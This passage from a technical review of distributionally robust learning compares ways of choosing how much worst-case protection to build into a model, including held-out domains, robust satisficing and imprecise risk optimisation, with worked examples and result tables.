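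Their two examples show why the mean isn't enough for choosing δ. In the portfolio problem, the mean was highest at δ = 0, so choosing by the mean would give no protection, even though such a small dataset leaves a lot of uncertainty. On the breast cancer data, the mean was highest at δ = 0.2. Doubling δ to 0.4 brought the mean back to its level at δ = 0 but increased the reduction in variance from 33% to almost 40%, so a developer who cares about consistency might prefer the higher setting.

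Gotoh and colleagues also attribute the improvement that protection sometimes brings in mean reward to the curvature of the reward function. This improvement is small and disappears as the dataset grows. Developers therefore shouldn't expect gains in average performance to justify protection, at least without a distribution shift.

Resampling single examples simulates new data from the same population. To simulate new domains, a developer would have to resample whole domains, which requires many of them. If one of ten hospitals is of an unusual type, about 35% of the resampled datasets will leave it out, and the estimated frontier will depend heavily on how often it appears. Resampling also cannot produce a type of hospital that is missing from the original data.

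### Holding out whole domains

Another option is to leave out one training domain at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing one. Li, Gouk and Hospedales compared this with the more common practice of holding out examples from the training domains. They trained linear classifiers, most of them on features from a frozen image network, and used each method to choose only the regularisation strength. The table gives accuracy on domains not used in training or selection. OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects, SVIRO contains images of car interiors, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs.

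| Dataset | Selection by held-out domains | Selection by held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| OfficeHome | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| SVIRO | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4% | 38.8% |

Tuning on held-out domains rather than held-out examples led to stronger regularisation on every dataset and clearly better accuracy on three of them. Results with a smaller image network were similar. These findings contradict Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who recommended held-out examples. Li, Gouk and Hospedales attribute the disagreement to noise, because the earlier comparison tried only 20 settings per method with three repetitions, too few to tune a deep network reliably. They call their own result decisive, but while it is strong evidence for linear classifiers, it doesn't show that held-out domains would be a better guide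 when tuning is as noisy as it is for deep networks.

The developer still has to decide how to combine the scores from the held-out domains. Both the average error and the worst error had drawbacks in the intensive-care study. One way to avoid these drawbacks is to measure how far each setting falls short of the best setting in each domain, then choose the setting with the smallest maximum shortfall. Suppose low, medium and high protection give error rates of 10%, 11% and 14% in an easy hospital and 40%, 36% and 35% in a hard one. Minimising the worst error would lead the developer to choose high protection, although its error rate is only one point lower than medium's in the hard hospital and three points higher in the easy one. The maximum shortfall is 5 points for low protection, 1 for medium and 4 for high, so the developer would choose medium.

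The range of settings tested should also be wide enough that accuracy falls on both sides of the best one. Suppose five levels of protection, from least to most conservative, give accuracies of 61%, 68%, 80%, 71% and 66% on held-out domains. A developer who tried only the two extremes would choose the most conservative setting, which is 14 points less accurate than the middle one.

### Can one regulariser serve both aims?

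Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that a developer may not have to choose between average and worst-case performance when setting the regularisation. They start from an upper bound on a model's average risk over new domains. The bound is the sum of the training risk, two terms for the complexity of the set of candidate models, and an allowance for sampling error. Complexity here means how well the candidates could fit random noise.

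The first complexity term depends on the total number of examples and the second only on the number of domains. For linear models, each term is typically inversely proportional to the square root of that number. With five domains of 1,000 images each, the second term is about 32 times as large as the first. This is why generalising to new domains requires simpler models, and so stronger regularisation, than generalising to new examples from familiar domains.

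To get from the average to the worst case, they use Cantelli's inequality. With probability 1 − κ, the risk in a new domain is at most

average risk + √((1 − κ)/κ × variance of the risk across domains).

The worst-case bound covers most domains rather than all of them. Its derivation replaces the unknown variance with an upper limit that depends only on the bound on the average risk. The worst-case bound therefore rises and falls with the average-case bound, so the same regularisation strength minimises both.

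The argument is correct for the bounds, but it replaces the variance, which is what makes the two aims conflict. In the two-domain example with the true variance, Cantelli's expression at κ = 0.1 is the average risk plus three times the standard deviation. This equals 81 at c = 1 and reaches its minimum of 25 at c = 5, whereas the average risk is smallest at c = 1, so the two aims favour different predictions.

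The lab-test example shows the same problem with an actual regulariser. Suppose the lab test has a noise variance of 1 at every training hospital, and the developer adds a penalty of μw² on the model's weight w on the test. The weight is then 2/(3 + μ). In future, nine in ten hospitals will have a noise variance of 1 and the rest a variance of 4.

| Penalty μ | Weight on the test | Average risk | Risk in the noisy hospital |
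|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (best on average) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.78 |
| 3 (best in the worst case) | 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

The best penalty for the worst case is ten times the best penalty for the average.

The experiments nevertheless support the claim for ordinary regularisation. When Li, Gouk and Hospedales scored their linear classifiers by the worst held-out domain instead of the average, the best regularisation strength barely changed. A likely reason is that ordinary regularisation mostly prevents overfitting, which harms a model in every domain. A penalty aimed at an unstable feature, however, helps in some domains and harms in others. It therefore seems reasonable to tune ordinary regularisation once, on held-out domains, but not to assume that one radius or one invariance penalty suits both aims.

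### Fixing an acceptable loss

A radius is hard to choose partly because it has no everyday meaning. Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, asks the developer for an acceptable loss, τ, instead. It then looks for the model with the smallest k for which

expected loss under P ≤ τ + k × d(P, P̂)

for every distribution P, where P̂ is the training distribution and d is a distance, usually Wasserstein. The model's average training loss can't exceed τ, and k limits how quickly the loss can grow beyond τ as the data move away from the training distribution. No distribution is excluded, but the permitted loss is higher for more distant ones. Developers usually set τ to (1 + ε) times the lowest attainable training loss, so ε = 0.1 means accepting a training loss 10% above the minimum.

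In the two-domain example, d can be the change in B's share. The table shows the prediction for each acceptable average risk and how much the risk rises when B becomes more common.

| Acceptable average risk τ | ε | Prediction c | Rise in risk per 10-point rise in B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2 | 6 |
| 13 | 0.44 | 3 | 4 |
| 18 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 25 | 1.78 | 5 | 0 |

These predictions are the same as those for chi-square balls of radius ε. Robust satisficing therefore adds no new models here, but hospital staff can understand "accept an average risk of 10 instead of 9" more easily than "use a radius of 1/9".

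*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) found a similar correspondence in linear regression with a loss such as absolute error. DRO minimises the training loss plus r times the size of the weights, where r is the radius. Robust satisficing picks the smallest weights that keep the training loss below τ. For each value of ε, there is a radius at which DRO gives the same model.

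They claim that ε is nevertheless easier to tune. In a simulation with a shift between training and test data, DRO and robust satisficing reached about the same lowest error. DRO was best at r = 0.215 and beat ERM up to about 0.24, a margin of 12% above its best value. Robust satisficing was best at ε = 0.285 and beat ERM up to about 0.4, a margin of 40%. But if the developer writes the setting as 1 + ε, the margin runs from 1.285 to 1.4, which is only 9%. The advantage depends on the scale, and a developer could get the same effect by relabelling the radius, so the stronger argument for ε is that people can understand it.

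The simulation also favoured protection. The true weights shrank towards zero, from 2 and −1 in the training data to 1.8 and −0.9 in the test data, and both robust methods shrink a model's weights in the same way. Li, Xu and Zhan say they chose the shift with this in mind. If the true weights had grown instead, shrinking the model's weights would have increased the error.

They also prove that, without a shift and with enough data, the model's loss is at most 1 + ε times the lowest attainable loss. With a shift, their bound on regret includes an extra term, (2 + ε) × L × the size of the shift, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change. Every term in this bound that involves ε grows with ε, so the bound is smallest at ε = 0, although ε = 0.285 worked best in the simulation. As with the shared regulariser, the setting that minimises a bound needn't minimise the risk. This bound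 doesn't reflect the benefit of protection because it replaces k, which falls as ε rises, with its upper limit L.

### One model for every level of protection

All these procedures fix the level of protection before deployment. Imprecise risk optimisation, proposed by Singh and colleagues, leaves the choice to the user. It trains a single model that takes both an input x and a protection level λ, and the user can change λ at any time without retraining. λ is the CVaR level, so setting it to 0 optimises average performance and setting it to 1 optimises worst-case performance. Singh and colleagues considered letting users weight each domain instead, but decided that such weights are hard to interpret and that users might overweight the easiest domains.

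In the two-domain example, the ideal model adjusts its prediction to the user's λ. It predicts 1/(1 − λ), up to a maximum of 5, and has no regret for any user. A fixed prediction of 1 has a regret of 56 for a user who wants λ = 1, and a fixed prediction of 5 has a regret of 16 for a user who wants λ = 0. The best fixed compromise, about 4.1, still has a regret of 9.7 for both users.

Training is harder because every λ has its own objective. A simple approach is to draw λ evenly between 0 and 1 and minimise the average. Singh and colleagues object that this amounts to a precise belief about what users want. They look instead for changes that help at some values of λ without harming any others:

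1. Draw several values of λ from an adjustable distribution between 0 and 1.
2. For each value, compute the model's risk in every training domain, combine the risks into the CVaR and find its gradient.
3. Adjust the distribution until the average of the gradients is as short as possible.
4. Move the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction to that average.
5. Repeat until the average gradient is close to zero.

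Suppose the model has two parameters, and the gradients for two values of λ are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). With equal weights, their average is (1.5, 1), and a step against it would lower the first objective but raise the second. The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with 20% of the weight on the first gradient and 80% on the second. A small step against this average lowers both objectives by the same amount. If the shortest average is zero, no small change can improve one objective without worsening another, and training stops.

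If the network is flexible enough to be optimal at every λ, the distribution hardly matters, because minimising the average under any distribution that covers the whole range gives the same solution. Step 3 is useful when the network has to compromise between values of λ. Even then, its guarantee is approximate in practice, because the algorithm uses a sample of λ values and a limited family of distributions. Increasing the number of sampled values, m, requires more computation, while the error in the estimated gradient shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

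Singh and colleagues prove that the extra risk at the user's chosen λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√m, where n is the number of examples per domain. However, the proof assumes fixed weights on the domains' risks, which CVaR doesn't use because it counts only the domains with the highest risks. The result also covers only risk in the training domains, so it gives no guarantee for a new domain.

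### How much regret the method avoids

In the first experiments, Singh and colleagues measured each model's largest regret over all values of λ. The synthetic data came from 250 training domains in which the target depended linearly on the input, with a slope close to 1 in about half the domains and close to −1 in the rest. The bike-rental test was described earlier. The two synthetic columns come from separate comparisons, so figures can be compared only within a column.

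| Training | Synthetic, first comparison | Synthetic, second comparison | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, λ fixed at 0 | 6.18 | – | 4.81 |
| Worst case, λ fixed at 1 | 2.01 | – | 0.66 |
| λ as an input, drawn evenly | – | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Imprecise risk optimisation | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The fixed models were bound to do worse on this measure because they give every user the same predictions. The model in the third row is a fairer comparison because it also receives the user's λ. Imprecise risk optimisation had 40% less regret than that model on the synthetic data and 42% less on bike rentals, which suggests that the search for shared improvements helps. But on bike rentals, training for the worst case was better than drawing λ evenly, so letting the user choose is no advantage if the model predicts poorly for some choices.

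### When the right λ depends on the domain

The second test used a version of the coloured digits with ten training domains. The share of red digits that belonged to the class 5–9 was below 15% in seven of them, and 58%, 70% and 99% in the other three. The table covers three of the eleven test domains, those with shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. At 0%, colour was related to class roughly as it was in most of the training domains. At 50% the two were unrelated, and at 100% the usual relationship was reversed. As before, shape gave the right class 75% of the time.

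| Method | Usual colours | Uninformative colours | Reversed colours | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% | 45.9 |
| V-REx | 72.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% | 31.5 |
| λ as an input, drawn evenly | 96.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 31.7 |
| Imprecise risk optimisation | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Oracle (shape only) | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 26.5 |

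Regret here is the difference, in percentage points, between a method's accuracy and the best attainable accuracy, which is 100%, 75% and 100% in the three domains. The regrets for ERM, Group DRO and the oracle differ from those in the paper (72.7, 46.9 and 27.9), which don't match the accuracies it reports.

Imprecise risk optimisation seems to combine the strengths of ERM and V-REx because its row reports predictions made at different values of λ. Singh and colleagues set λ to 0 for the domain with the usual colours and close to 1 for the other two, so the results assume that users know which kind of domain they are in. A user who doesn't know which domain comes next still faces the original trade-off. If the model behaves like ERM at λ = 0, as its accuracy in the first domain suggests, a user who wrongly chose 0 in the third domain would get an accuracy of about 28%.

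The advantage of knowing the domain comes entirely from the three test domains where colour is closest to its usual meaning. Over all eleven domains, the method's accuracy averages 74.7%, compared with 70.7% for V-REx. Over the other eight, it averages 69.9%, compared with 70.2% for V-REx. The method also has slightly higher maximum regret than the oracle, which ignores colour and needs no information from the user.

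Someone who knows that colours are reversed could in principle reach 100% accuracy by reversing the rule. But users can't convey this knowledge through λ, which only sets how much risk they will accept. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a particular domain and a suitable λ remains unclear. A doctor with a few labelled local cases might do better to adapt the model than to adjust λ.

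The range of λ also can't extend beyond the training domains. On the standard coloured digits, where only the test domain reverses the colours, accuracy at λ = 1 was 28.4%, about the same as for Group DRO. Adding λ times the variance of the domain risks to the objective, as in V-REx, raised accuracy to 71.4% with random initialisation. V-REx alone had to start from an ERM model to do as well. The user's λ can therefore control an invariance penalty as well as the weight on the worst domain, although this test doesn't show how well the combined model performs at intermediate settings.

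### Guarantees without a chosen λ

Standard learning theory bounds a model's error on new data from the distribution that produced the training data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio et al., 2024) extends such bounds to every distribution in a credal set, which it proposes to infer from several training datasets. The guarantee doesn't depend on a choice of λ or on a probability for each domain.

This has the same drawback as other worst-case guarantees. If the set contains every mixture of A and B, a bound on the risk of predicting c = 2 must be at least 64, even though the average risk is 10. The theory is therefore better suited to checking whether a model is safe enough over a stated range of conditions than to choosing how much average performance to give up.

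### Helping users choose

Singh and colleagues assume that users know how much risk they want to avoid, but list this assumption as one of the method's main limitations. Few doctors could say whether they want λ = 0.5 or λ = 0.75. Lu and colleagues' continual-learning method may be easier to use because users set a weight for each task, and the tasks are familiar.

Robust satisficing suggests a more natural question: how much average performance would the user give up for protection? In the two-domain example, a doctor who accepts an average risk of 10 instead of 9 gets a prediction of 2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Accepting an average risk of 13 corresponds to λ = 0.67, and accepting 18 corresponds to λ = 0.75. The developer could use domains held out of training to show the doctor the average and worst-domain risk for each option. The doctor would choose an option, and the software would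 set λ to match.

Singh and colleagues expect that questions like these may produce a range of plausible values of λ. Averaging these values isn't always the right response. If a doctor finds 0.5 and 0.75 equally plausible, the average is 0.625, which gives a prediction of 2.67, whereas minimising the average of the two objectives gives 3. The results differ because equal steps in λ don't have equal effects, so it is safer to ask users about outcomes than about λ.
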